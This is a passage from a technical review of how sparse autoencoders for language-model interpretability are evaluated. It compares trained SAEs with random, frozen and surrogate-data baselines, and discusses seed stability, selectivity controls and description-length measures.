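The table gives the averages over three random seeds for the BatchTopK design with about 160 latents active. Sparse probing uses the single best latent for each concept.

| Model and layer | SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
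| Gemma, layer 12 | Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| | Soft-frozen | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| | Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| | Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |
| Gemma, layer 19 | Fully trained | 0.887 | 0.806 | 0.512 |
| | Soft-frozen | 0.812 | 0.758 | 0.509 |
| | Frozen decoder | 0.555 | 0.730 | 0.493 |
| | Frozen encoder | 0.562 | 0.722 | 0.492 |
| Llama, layer 16 | Fully trained | 0.805 | 0.766 | 0.533 |
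| | Soft-frozen | 0.699 | 0.752 | 0.519 |
| | Frozen decoder | 0.426 | 0.689 | 0.491 |
| | Frozen encoder | 0.424 | 0.713 | 0.492 |

Korznikov and colleagues state in their abstract that the baselines match fully trained SAEs, but the figures they cite come from different baselines. The 0.73 for causal editing is from the soft-frozen SAE, and the 0.69 for sparse probing is from the frozen decoder. No single baseline matched the trained SAE on everything. Trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, and they were significantly better at sparse probing in 21 and at causal editing in 20. With only three seeds, the lack of a significant difference in the remaining comparisons is weak evidence that the scores are equal.

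Some baselines score close to the trained SAEs on causal editing because half of the score is for leaving other attributes unchanged, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. One frozen-decoder SAE on Llama explained none of the variance and had chance-level probing accuracy, but still scored 0.485. At Gemma's layer 19 and in Llama, even the trained SAEs barely exceed 0.5, so a baseline can match them without editing anything successfully. At Gemma's layer 12, where editing does work, the frozen decoder keeps only about a quarter of the trained SAE's advantage over 0.5.

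Sparse probing distinguishes the SAEs less well. At layer 12, the frozen-decoder SAE keeps 87 per cent of the trained SAE's advantage over chance, even though its dictionary has learned nothing. The soft-frozen SAE keeps 72 per cent. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that among tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by chance. The frozen-decoder SAE's trained encoder may also contribute, because sparse probing depends on when latents fire, which the encoder determines.

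The auto-interpretability scores came from one run with 200 latents for each SAE. The trained SAE averaged 0.90 and the soft-frozen one 0.88, against 0.5 for guessing. With a frozen encoder, only about 30 per cent of latents scored above 0.7. The score therefore hardly distinguishes a freely trained dictionary from a restricted one, but it falls when the encoder's directions are random.

These baselines measure how much the scores depend on the SAE's learned directions. Korznikov and colleagues present them as a test of whether SAEs decompose a model's internal mechanisms or exploit spurious correlations in the data, but the baselines can't separate those possibilities because every version of the SAE reads activations from the same trained model on the same text. If the model has learned to represent positive sentiment, a latent with a random direction may still pick up some of that signal.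 The scores therefore don't show whether the information comes from the model or from its input.

### How far a soft-frozen dictionary can move

The soft-frozen SAE gives the paper its closest results, but its dictionary is only partly random. Let $r$ be a vector's random starting direction. At a cosine of 0.8, the vector can become

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$$

where $u$ is any direction at right angles to $r$. Training can choose $u$ freely, so 0.6 of the vector's length may lie in a learned direction. By comparison, the best of 73,728 purely random vectors would typically have a cosine of only about 0.09 with a given direction in Gemma's activations.

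Several latents can also share a learned direction. If $m$ of them fire equally strongly and their random parts are at right angles to one another, the cosine between their sum and $u$ is

$$\frac{0.6\,m}{\sqrt{0.64\,m + 0.36\,m^2}}$$

This value is 0.83 for four latents and 0.92 for ten. The random parts point in different directions and partly average out, while the learned parts add up.

Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any soft-frozen vector starting close enough to a given feature (a cosine of 0.8 or more) to match it exactly after training is below $10^{-315}$. They infer that the SAE must work by combining nearly fixed random directions. The calculation rules out an exact match, but not the partial alignment described above, which is possible for almost any feature.

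Their own results suggest that the partial alignment matters. They repeated the experiment at Gemma's layer 12 with stricter limits:

| Minimum cosine with the start | Length free to learn | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
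| Fully frozen | 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

The last row uses the same kind of random start as the soft-frozen SAEs. The frozen decoder in the earlier table scored higher on explained variance because its random vectors followed the covariance of real activations and so carried some information about the data. Here, freeing 0.31 of each vector's length closes 62 per cent of the gap in explained variance between the fully frozen and fully trained SAEs, and most of the gap in causal editing. So small movements of the dictionary are useful, and the soft-frozen results don't show that random directions would do as well.

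### A task that needs learned directions

A random dictionary does much worse when a task depends on many latents at once. In *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching*, Yang, Meng and colleagues (2026) matched items across formal systems, such as the same theorem written for two proof checkers. They ran each item through Gemma-2-9B, averaged its SAE latents and looked for the candidate with the most similar pattern. They gave more weight to rare latents and none to a latent that fires on every item.

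The score is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the correct answer, so it is 1 if the correct answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. The random dictionary had the same width, sparsity and rarity weighting as the learned one. "Text only" is the best of several methods that compare words or strings of letters.

| Match | Text only | Raw activations | Random dictionary | Learned, unweighted | Learned, weighted |
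|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lean to Isabelle | 0.825 | 0.912 | 0.865 | 0.882 | 0.961 |
| Lean to HOL Light | 0.741 | 0.539 | 0.349 | 0.493 | 0.898 |
| Lean to Metamath | 0.615 | 0.210 | 0.146 | 0.095 | 0.661 |
| Chinese to English terms | 0.230 | 0.650 | 0.533 | 0.404 | 0.754 |

The random dictionary did worse than both the weighted learned dictionary and the raw activations on every task that Yang and colleagues tried, so rarity weighting doesn't help unless the latents respond to something specific.

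This is good evidence that the learned directions carry useful structure, but weaker evidence about where that structure comes from. For Metamath, comparing the text alone scored 0.615, not far below the SAE's 0.661. The result for the Chinese terms is harder to explain by similarity of text, since they share almost no text with their English counterparts.

### Training again from another random start

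Another control on the dictionary is to train several SAEs on the same activations with different random seeds. A latent that appears in only one run depends partly on the seed. If it appears in every run, it doesn't depend on a particular seed, but it may still come from the input, as a latent for "Thursday" might.

Paulo and Belrose, who found the 30 per cent overlap on Llama 3 8B described earlier, pair the latents of two SAEs to maximise total similarity. They count a latent as shared if matching by encoder vector and matching by dictionary vector give it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in both cases. Two SAEs on Pythia-160M, each with 32,768 latents, shared 42 per cent of them. Across nine runs, about 35 per cent of latents appeared in only one. Overlap was higher for ReLU SAEs than for TopK ones and fell as dictionaries grew.

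Latents without a partner can still be easy to explain. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865. Its closest counterpart in the other SAE fired on characters inside longer words. A good explanation therefore doesn't show that another run would produce the same latent.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2. About 52 per cent of latents reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, and about 10 per cent reappeared in at most 5 per cent of them. These figures are not directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's, because the models and dictionary sizes differ and the matching rule used only the dictionary vectors. Longer training reduced the unstable share, which levelled off at about 8 per cent after 10 billion tokens.

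Individual unstable latents rarely reappeared, but together they covered much the same part of the activation space in every run, so they were not pure noise. An SAE can describe a plane with one vector pointing north and another pointing east, or with two diagonal vectors, and the choice may depend on the seed. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with 100 artificial features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs consistently found the other 80, while those in the plane had only about a 25 per cent chance of reappearing.

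Removing unstable latents from the reconstruction also did much less damage than removing stable ones, even though Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents to allow for their lower firing rates. Descriptions of unstable latents mentioned parts of words more often (39 per cent, against 11 per cent for stable latents).

Stability can also reveal a difference between trained and random networks that auto-interpretability scores miss. When Gerasimov and colleagues used a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable latents disappeared, although explanations could still score highly. One possible reason is that 16,384 latents had to cover a vocabulary of about 50,000 items, and the random embeddings didn't favor any particular way of grouping them. A larger dictionary, with enough latents for every item, might be more stable even on a random network.

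Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, varied the amount of training data instead of the seed. They compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. Reconstruction and several other scores were often close to the reference's after 5 million tokens. The table gives the share of latents in Gemma-2-2B that matched the reference under Paulo and Belrose's rule, and the share that matched under a looser rule, which requires the encoder and dictionary vectors to have the same partner but sets no minimum similarity.

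| Training tokens | ReLU: same partner | ReLU: shared | BatchTopK: same partner | BatchTopK: shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 76% | 28% | 67% | 2% |
| 25 million | 83% | 41% | 80% | 17% |
| 50 million | 85% | 47% | 83% | 29% |

An SAE can therefore reach good overall scores long before its individual latents settle. The looser measure needs more caution, because some of the agreement may come from shared starting weights and not from the SAEs converging on the same features. Ghosh and colleagues list three example pairs, and in two of them the latents have the same position in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely if the SAEs had started from different random weights. In one of these pairs the vectors are barely similar, with an average cosine below 0.2.

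### A geometry of categories that also fits nonsense

Altering the data tests a different kind of claim. Park et al. (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, argue that language models represent categories as polytopes, which are shapes with flat sides, such as triangles and pyramids. "Mammal", "bird" and "fish" might form the corners of one polytope. The theory also predicts right angles in hierarchies. For example, the vector for "animal" should be at right angles to the difference between the vectors for "mammal" and "animal". Park et al. tested the theory on Gemma and Llama 3 with more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning.

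In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the analysis with five made-up categories, each containing roughly a hundred unrelated objects. These categories also formed polytopes and had the predicted right angles. They got the same result for the animal categories after replacing Gemma's output vectors, which it uses to score possible next tokens, with random ones.

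The result follows from a step in the method called whitening. This rescales the output vectors $\gamma(y)$ so that they vary equally in all directions:

$$g(y) = \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1/2}\big(\gamma(y) - \mathbb{E}[\gamma]\big)$$

Whitening pushes the vectors for different tokens towards right angles. Suppose that they are exactly at right angles and have length one. Let a category contain $n$ tokens and represent it by their average, $m_A$. For any smaller group within it, with average $m_B$,

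$$m_A \cdot m_B = \frac{1}{n} = m_A \cdot m_A \quad\Longrightarrow\quad m_A \cdot (m_B - m_A) = 0$$

The predicted right angle appears however one chooses the groups, so it can't show that the model knows a mammal is an animal.

Gemma-2B has many more vocabulary items than dimensions (2,048), so its vectors can't all be exactly at right angles to each other. But Golechha and colleagues point out that the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{2048}$, or about 0.02, so even random directions are nearly at right angles. A few random points in a high-dimensional space also form a polytope with a corner at each point, because a point almost never lies inside the shape formed by the others. The angles would be evidence of learned structure only if they were closer to 90 degrees than those between random vectors.

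Their other test found joy and sadness nearly at right angles, although one might expect opposites to point in opposite directions. This objection is less decisive because the two words also have a lot in common as names for emotions. The nonsense categories are a better control, much like a control task for probes, because they keep the method and the model but remove the relationship that the geometry was supposed to reflect. The circle of months is a different case, since twelve unrelated vectors would be unlikely to fall into calendar order.

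### Sentences made of invented words

*Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (Hall Maudslay and Cotterell, 2021) tests whether probes for grammar rely on the meanings of words. For example, a probe might link "dog" to "barked" because their meanings are related, regardless of the sentence's structure. The paper separates grammar from meaning, as Noam Chomsky did with "Colourless green ideas sleep furiously", which is grammatical but makes no sense.

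They took sentences from a collection annotated with grammatical links and replaced the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with invented words. Each invented word had an ending that fitted the grammatical role of the word it replaced, such as a plural ending for a plural noun. The correct links stayed the same. They called these Jabberwocky sentences, after Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem.

The researchers trained two kinds of probe on ordinary sentences, using activations from BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, and tested them on sentences with real words and sentences with invented ones. The perceptron probe found on average 15.4 percentage points fewer of the links between words when the words were invented. With BERT, it still found 20.4 points more than a baseline that had only word vectors and positions.

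The other, the structural probe, predicts how many links separate two words. Its score is the rank correlation between predicted and true distances. On ordinary sentences, BERT beat a baseline that uses only the sentence's length by 0.078, and RoBERTa beat it by 0.074. On Jabberwocky sentences, these leads fell to 0.037 and 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, slightly below the 0.584 from linking each word to its neighbour.

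These falls show that the probes' predictions depend on real words, but they don't show how much syntax the networks represent. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell note that the probes may be the cause, since they were trained on ordinary sentences and may have learned to rely on the meaning available there. A fairer test would also train the probes on Jabberwocky sentences, but the researchers did not have enough invented words. The networks may also process invented words differently, since their tokenisers split them into unfamiliar combinations of pieces.

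### Random tokens and surrogate data for SAEs

The equivalent test for an SAE would be to train it on a language model's activations for random sequences of tokens. If the same latents appeared, they would not depend on the grammar or meaning of the text. No published study appears to have done this. The nearest experiment is the noise-input control of Heap and colleagues, in which auto-interpretability scores fell to chance. That control destroys both the identity and the order of the words, while random tokens would keep their identity, so "Thursday" would still have its usual vector.

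This difference probably matters a great deal. Dooms and Wilhelm found that a single token was enough to activate 76 per cent of an SAE's latents. An SAE trained on random tokens could therefore find many of the same latents and get good explanation scores for them. That would confirm that single tokens account for much of what SAEs find, but it would show little about the remaining latents.

Surrogate data is artificial input that keeps some statistics of the real data and destroys the rest. It would allow finer comparisons, and the table lists some possible versions.

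| Surrogate | Keeps | Destroys |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens drawn with equal probability | the vocabulary | word frequencies and all context |
| Tokens drawn at their real frequencies | word frequencies | which words occur together |
| Each passage with its tokens shuffled | frequencies and topic | word order |
| Text generated from the frequencies of adjacent pairs | frequencies and common pairs | longer phrases, grammar and topic |
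| Random activations with matched covariance | the overall spread of the activations | the text and any sparse structure beyond that spread |
| Sums of a few random vectors | sparsity | the text and the model's own directions |

A latent for "York" after "New" shows why the choice matters. Suppose "New" makes up one token in 1,000 and "York" one in 10,000. If a researcher draws tokens independently at these rates, the pair appears about once in 10 million positions, too rarely for an SAE to gain much from a latent for it. Text generated from adjacent pairs would contain "New York" as often as real text does. If the latent appeared with this text but not with independent tokens, the pair's frequency would be a likely explanation.

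The last two surrogates replace the activations themselves, so researchers can use them to test whether reconstruction is good merely because the vectors have a certain spread or are sparse. But artificial activations come with no text, so nobody can explain where a latent fires or test the latent on labelled concepts. Korznikov and colleagues' 3,200 artificial features have the same limitation, which is why their test covers only reconstruction and recovery.

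Even with good surrogate text, a trained model would be an imperfect control, because its weights still contain what it learned from real text. Suppose an SAE trained on random tokens finds a latent for days of the week. Nothing in the random text links Monday and Tuesday, but the trained embeddings place them near each other. The latent would then reflect structure the model had learned, and it would be wrong to conclude that it came from the data just because it appears on random text.

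A latent that disappears is also hard to interpret. A model may have learned to follow a legal argument, but it can't do so when the input contains no argument, so the missing latent would show only that nonsense doesn't trigger this ability. Random tokens are also unlike anything the model met in training, so it may produce unusual activations that are weak evidence of its normal behaviour. Seonglae Cho and others, whom Gerasimov and colleagues cite, took the opposite approach. They trained SAEs on text generated by the model itself, reasoning that outside text may be partly unfamiliar to the model, and found that the latents became more stable across seeds.

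A post on whether SAEs find the model's own features describes a thought experiment with a more selective change to the data. A language model is trained on a large collection of text without Wikipedia, and an SAE is then trained on the model's activations for text that includes it. The post predicts that the SAE would find latents for Wikipedia's citation format or neutral style, although the model had never seen them and so nothing in its training would have led it to dedicate directions to them.

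This design keeps the input coherent and removes one known source of learning, but the model could still recognise Wikipedia's citations from similar formats elsewhere. A cleaner test would use a format invented after the model's training that doesn't closely resemble any earlier one. If an SAE found a latent for that format, the model could not have learned the format in training, but the latent might still combine things the model had learned, such as brackets, numbers and dates.

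## Selectivity and description length for sparse dictionaries

Hewitt and Liang could measure a probe's memorisation by randomising the labels it learns from. An SAE learns without labels, which are used only later, when someone searches the dictionary for a latent that matches a concept such as positive sentiment. A researcher can build a control for this search either by searching the same dictionary for a meaningless concept or by searching for the same concept in a dictionary trained on a random network or on altered text.

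### Searching for a meaningless concept

A control task gives each word type a random label, so the natural counterpart for an SAE is a random set of word types. Suppose the real concept is the days of the week. The researcher draws seven other words, each about as common as the day it replaces, and marks every occurrence of them in the text. The researcher then looks for the latent that best picks out the marked positions, exactly as for the days, and repeats this with many random sets. The SAE's selectivity for the concept is

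$$S = \text{best score for the real concept} - \text{average best score for the random concepts}$$

No published study appears to have calculated this quantity, so this example is hypothetical. Let the score be F1, defined as $2PR/(P+R)$, where precision $P$ is the share of a latent's firings that fall on the concept and recall $R$ is the share of the concept's occurrences on which the latent fires. Suppose the dictionary has one latent for each common word and one that fires on every day of the week. The real concept then scores 1. For seven random words, the best latent fires on only one. If the words are equally common, its precision is 1 and its recall is 1/7, so its F1 is 0.25 and the selectivity is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. Without the latent for all seven days, the real concept would also score 0.25, and the selectivity would be zero.

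The number of latents that the researcher may combine matters in the same way as the size of a probe's hidden layer. With seven latents, the dictionary detects the days and the random words equally well, so selectivity is zero even if the dictionary contains a single latent for all the days. Selectivity is also zero for a one-word concept such as "Thursday", because almost any other common word has a latent too.

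*A is for Absorption* (2024) looks for latents that detect a token's first letter, which is a fixed property of the token type. The paper trains a linear probe for each letter and picks the latent whose encoder direction is most similar to the probe's. Choosing the latent by sparse probing instead gave nearly identical results. One could add a control by dividing the vocabulary into 26 arbitrary groups, with the same sizes as the first-letter groups, and repeating the search.

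A low score for a real concept is hard to interpret, because the model may represent the concept even if no single latent captures it. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) studied sentences in which GPT-2 Small has to name the person who receives an object. Their SAEs sometimes split a binary property into many latents with no clear meaning. When one relevant concept was slightly stronger in the activations than another, the SAEs tended to learn only the stronger one. They compared the SAEs with dictionaries built from labels, which show how well a dictionary could do on the same task.

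Makelov and colleagues also search in the other direction, assigning each latent the property from a list that has the highest F1. They point out that the best match for any latent is the property "this latent fires", so the list has to be limited to simple properties. With a long list, as with a large dictionary, something will fit by chance.

Chanin tried a different kind of meaningless target on artificial activations built from 16,384 known features. The SAEs had only 4,096 latents, so Chanin assumed that they would learn roughly the 4,096 most common features and used the rest as a negative control. A good benchmark score should correlate with an SAE's true quality when the target is a feature the SAE covers, but not otherwise. Sparse probing with one latent passed this test for single features, with a rank correlation of 0.70 for covered features and 0.01 for the others. Targeted Probe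 Perturbation, a SAEBench score that measures the damage to probes when latents are deleted, failed it at its usual setting, with correlations of −0.03 for covered features and 0.42 for the others.

### The best of 73,728 chance latents

The search itself can produce a good score, as Korznikov and colleagues suspected of their dictionary with 73,728 latents. To see how large the effect can be, suppose that none of the latents has anything to do with the concept. Each fires on a random half of the examples, independently of the others, and the researcher may take firing to mean either yes or no. On $n$ examples, half of them positive, a latent's accuracy has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of $1/(2\sqrt{n})$. The best of $2 \times 73{,}728 = 147{,}456$ attempts lies about 4.47 standard deviations above the mean:

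$$\text{best accuracy} \approx \frac12 + \frac{4.47}{2\sqrt{n}}$$

| Balanced examples | Best chance latent, same examples | The same latent on new examples |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 0.52 | 0.50 |

Someone who chooses a latent on 100 examples and measures its accuracy on the same examples could therefore report 72 per cent accuracy at detecting sentiment for a latent that has no relation to sentiment. Choosing the latent on one set of examples and scoring it on another removes the problem. Correcting for the number of latents tested also helps. With that correction, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the chosen latent would have to classify at least 75 of the 100 examples correctly.

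These assumptions are close to the worst case. Most latents rarely fire, and one that fires on 1 per cent of examples can't move far from 50 per cent accuracy. If all the latents were like this, the best on 100 examples would reach about 56 per cent. Latents that fire together also reduce the number of independent attempts in the search. But if a latent counts as active when it fires anywhere in a passage, it will be active much more often, which brings the result closer to the figures in the table.

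*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* demonstrates this kind of search effect on a BERT model with random weights. The paper correlates each principal component of each layer with the sentiment of 300 film reviews and finds several correlations that look significant, though they would probably not survive a correction for multiple comparisons. The paper calls this the easy case. In the harder cases, an effect is large compared with chance but no larger than in a randomised network.

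Testing on new examples doesn't remove those harder effects or the score for a random set of words. A word in the set stays in it from one passage to the next, so a latent for that word still works on the test data. The random concept therefore measures how well the dictionary picks out arbitrary words, which held-out data can't measure.

### Two controls at once

Random concepts test the search, but finding out whether a latent depends more on the network's training or on the text requires retraining the dictionary under controls. The controls in previous sections changed either the weights or the text. Training a dictionary on each combination of original or changed weights and original or changed text gives four dictionaries. The researcher can test all four on the same labelled concepts and the same held-out passages of real text, using each dictionary's own network. The scores below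 are invented.

| Text used to train the SAE | Trained weights | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Surrogate | 0.60 | 0.58 |

Starting from the ordinary SAE at 0.90, replacing the real text with surrogate text costs $0.90 - 0.60 = 0.30$. This is the data effect. Replacing the trained weights with random ones costs $0.90 - 0.82 = 0.08$, the training effect. With surrogate text, however, training the network adds only $0.60 - 0.58 = 0.02$. The interaction is the difference between the two benefits of training:

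$$(0.90 - 0.82) - (0.60 - 0.58) = 0.06$$

Three quarters of what training adds on real text disappears when the SAE learns from surrogate text. One explanation is that the network has learned to process something the surrogate lacks, such as word order. Changing both the text and the weights lowers the score by 0.32, less than the 0.38 obtained by adding the data effect and the training effect, because that sum counts the 0.06 interaction twice.

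The data effect is 0.30 with trained weights and 0.24 with random ones. This 0.06 difference may also arise because the random network blurs the difference between real and surrogate text. Heap and colleagues found some support for this in small random MLPs, whose outputs were fairly easy to encode sparsely whatever the input. The 0.06 alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

No published study appears to have filled in all four cells with SAEs. Heap and colleagues filled three: trained weights with real text, random weights with real text, and trained weights with noise. Noise would be a poor choice for completing the design because it already brings the auto-interpretability score down to chance with trained weights, so the score with random weights could hardly be lower. The interaction would then equal the training effect on real text and add no information. A useful surrogate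 has to keep the score above chance with trained weights, so that a drop with random weights can be measured.

Scores near the maximum cause the opposite problem. Suppose training raises the score from 0.97 to 0.99 on real text and from 0.70 to 0.80 on surrogate text. The interaction is $0.02 - 0.10 = -0.08$, so training appears to matter less on real text. But training removed two thirds of the errors on real text and only one third on surrogate text. In log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, the interaction is about $+0.58$. When the sign of the interaction depends on the scale, the researcher needs a harder test.

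Scores near their maximum can hide differences between SAEs. *A Symmetry-Matching Approach to Blind-Spot Reduction in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares a new SAE design with a standard one on artificial data. When the standard SAE's score left room for improvement, the new design raised a probe's AUC by 0.016, with a standard error of about the same size. As the signal in the data grew stronger, the standard SAE's score approached the maximum and the gain shrank to zero. In Chanin's experiment, nearly every trained SAE scored above 0.99 on single covered features with 16 latents, although their true quality varied from 0.56 to 0.79.

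Differences in the size of activations can also create an effect. If a ReLU SAE receives activations $s$ times as large, and its latents grow in proportion, its loss becomes

$$s^2\lVert h - \hat h\rVert_2^2 + \lambda s \sum_j |z_j| = s^2\Big(\lVert h - \hat h\rVert_2^2 + \frac{\lambda}{s}\sum_j |z_j|\Big)$$

Doubling the activations has the same effect as halving the sparsity penalty. If random weights produce larger activations than trained ones, the SAEs in the two columns will differ in sparsity. Rescaling the activations to a common size in all four cells, and matching how many latents fire, avoids this. Heap and colleagues note that the usual test, which measures how much of a model's prediction quality survives reconstruction, makes sense only for the trained network, because a random one predicts badly even without reconstruction.

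Small interactions are hard to measure because each one combines the errors of four scores. If those errors are independent and each has standard deviation $s$, the interaction has a standard deviation of $2s$. The one-latent sparse probing scores of Korznikov and colleagues' three fully trained BatchTopK SAEs at Gemma's layer 12 had a standard deviation of 0.026. With one SAE in each cell, the error in the interaction would be about 0.052, nearly as large as the interaction of 0.06. Twelve SAEs in each cell would reduce the error to 0.015. Some of the variation comes from the test itself. Chanin evaluated a single SAE five times and got a standard deviation of 0.009 with the original five datasets and 0.001 with a version that uses 113 datasets.

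Since the design offers several comparisons, it helps to decide in advance which of them matter. Yang and colleagues decided beforehand to keep their paper's claim about SAE features only if the learned dictionary was significantly better than a random one on at least 12 of 16 comparisons. If the random dictionary matched it to within noise on at least 8, they would instead credit the result to giving rare latents more weight.

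### Three description lengths

Description length offers another way to compare dictionaries, but the term can refer to three different messages.

| What one person sends | What the other person already has | What makes the message short |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | The latents' values | A few latents predict the labels |
| Activations | The dictionary | Few latents fire, in a predictable pattern |
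| The network's computation | The parts that the explanation uses | The network works through few, simple parts |

The message in the first row is the one Voita and Titov measured for probes, with latents in place of activations. It includes the bits needed to identify the chosen latent. Naming one of 73,728 latents and saying whether firing means yes or no takes $\log_2 147{,}456 \approx 17.2$ bits. The best chance latent on 100 examples gets 72 of them right. Sending the labels with its help takes another 85.5 bits, for a total of 102.7, which is more than the 100 bits needed without it. A latent with 90 correct answers would bring the total down to 64.1 bits. As with probes, a short message doesn't show whether the useful structure came from training.

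Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, apply description length to the activations themselves. One person sends the values of the latents that fire, and the other uses the dictionary to rebuild the activation. If $L_0$ latents fire out of $D$, and each value takes $B$ bits, the message for one token takes at most about

$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

bits. The logarithm is the cost of saying which latent fired. The dictionary also has to be sent, but only once, so its cost per token becomes negligible for a large dataset.

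For an SAE on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small with 25,000 latents, 65 of them firing and 7 bits per value, the formula gives 1,405 bits per token. Sending all 768 activation values at 7 bits each takes 5,376 bits. A dictionary could instead contain one vector for every possible text of 128 tokens, so that only one latent fires. Ayonrinde and colleagues put this at 13,993 bits, but they seem to have multiplied the two terms in the brackets. Adding them, as in the formula, gives $7 + 128\log_2 50{,}257 \approx 2{,}006$ bits. The SAE still has the shortest message, though the comparison favours it because it reproduces only 93 per cent of the variance.

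Description length gives a reason to prefer a dictionary that is sparse, but not as sparse as possible. To choose one, the researcher fixes an acceptable error, trains several SAEs that meet it, and rounds their values as coarsely as that error allows. The best SAE is the one whose rounded values take the fewest bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues also require each latent to make sense on its own, since an arbitrary compressed file would be short but unreadable.

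They tested the method on images of handwritten digits. Very wide SAEs learned something close to whole digits, and narrow ones learned small fragments or points. The SAE with the shortest description learned strokes that many digits share. These SAEs were trained directly on the images rather than on the activations of a language model or other network, so all the good structure the method found came from the data.

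### Why a short code for activations follows the data

The handwriting result is an example of a general pattern. The code for activations depends only on which activations occur and how often, and for a fixed network, the text determines both. Changing the text can therefore change which dictionary is best.

Ayonrinde and colleagues give an example with two properties, A and B, that are either present or absent. One dictionary has a latent for each. Another has three latents, for A alone, B alone and both together. Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation perfectly, but the second is always sparser if A and B ever occur together. Its code isn't always shorter. Let A and B each occur 10 per cent of the time:

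| How often A and B occur together | Two latents: active on average | Three latents: active on average | Two latents: bits | Three latents: bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, as if independent | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 8% | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.94 | 0.69 |

Minimising description length keeps the properties separate in the first case and creates a latent for the combination in the second. This is better than minimising the number of active latents, which would favour the combination in both cases. But the result depends on how often the properties occur together in the text and, as with the red squares, not on how later layers use them.

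Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, develop this point mathematically. They assume that each activation is a sum of known concept vectors at right angles, and ask when the best SAE has latents that mix several concepts. If two concepts of length one always occur together and only one latent may fire, a latent for their sum leaves no error, while a latent for just one of them leaves a squared error of 1. If the two never occur together, separate latents also leave no error. Mencattini and colleagues conclude that mixing is "a data problem". Their proofs depend on simplified SAEs, so they are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size in a language model.

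They also derive conditions that any measure of mixing should meet, and they check existing scores on SAEs for Gemma and GPT-2. None of the widely used scores clearly passes, and auto-interpretability does worse than much simpler ones.

Training can change how compressible a network's activations are, so one could compare code lengths for a trained network and its re-randomised copy. The comparison would show what training did to the activations as a whole, but not whether the network computes with the vectors in the shorter code.

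A description of the computation has to include the weights. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) proposes splitting a network's weights into components that should add up to the original weights. Each component should be simple, and as few as possible should matter for any one input. For the earlier network that computes $g(x) + k(y)$, using the curve on which the data lie shortens a code for the activations but not a description of the computation.

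The data still affect the sum somewhat, because they determine which components a typical input needs, but they can't add a mechanism that the weights don't contain. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) generalises the idea and treats the description length of an explanation as a quantity to minimise. It names two practical difficulties. Automated methods need measures of faithfulness and complexity that are efficient to compute and optimise, and the usual measures of complexity assume unlimited computing power, which is a poor model of a human reader.

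### Removing the current token

Many latents respond mainly to the current token, so it is natural to ask what a dictionary adds once the token is known. This is conditional probing's question, asked of an SAE. Dooms and Wilhelm built an SAE around it. Their tokenised SAE adds a vector $v_t$ for the current token $t$ to the reconstruction:

$$\hat h = b + v_t + \sum_{j=1}^{m} z_j d_j$$

The vectors come from a lookup table with one entry per token. Each entry starts as the activation its token produces directly after the start marker, and training then adjusts it. The encoder is unchanged, but the latents no longer have to reconstruct the part of the activation that the token alone predicts.

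In GPT-2 Small, tokenised SAEs reached the same reconstruction quality with about 25 per cent fewer active latents, and they trained 6 to 10 times faster. Fewer than 5 per cent of their latents responded strongly to any single token. Dooms and Wilhelm also rated 20 latents from each SAE without knowing which SAE they came from. On a scale from 1 for single tokens to 5 for deep meaning, the average rating rose from 1.7 to 3.0 for TopK SAEs. Dooms and Wilhelm warn that the small sample gives only a preliminary indication.

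The lookup table handles one token at a time. Dooms and Wilhelm estimate that in an ordinary SAE for GPT-2, 35 to 45 per cent of latents reconstruct common single tokens and almost 70 per cent reconstruct common pairs. The tokenised version still has latents for pairs, including one for "shown that", "found that" and "revealed that". *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) argues that the training objective favours surface features like these, because even a design that encourages neighbouring tokens to have similar codes still has to reproduce the activation at each token separately.

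Conditioning on the token can also remove too much. The vector for "Thursday" in a trained network may contain what the model has learned about weekdays, and the table stores all of it. A tokenised SAE therefore separates what depends on context from what doesn't, but it doesn't separate learned structure from the data. To do that, one would train tokenised SAEs on both the trained network and its re-randomised copy, and compare what their latents add beyond the table.

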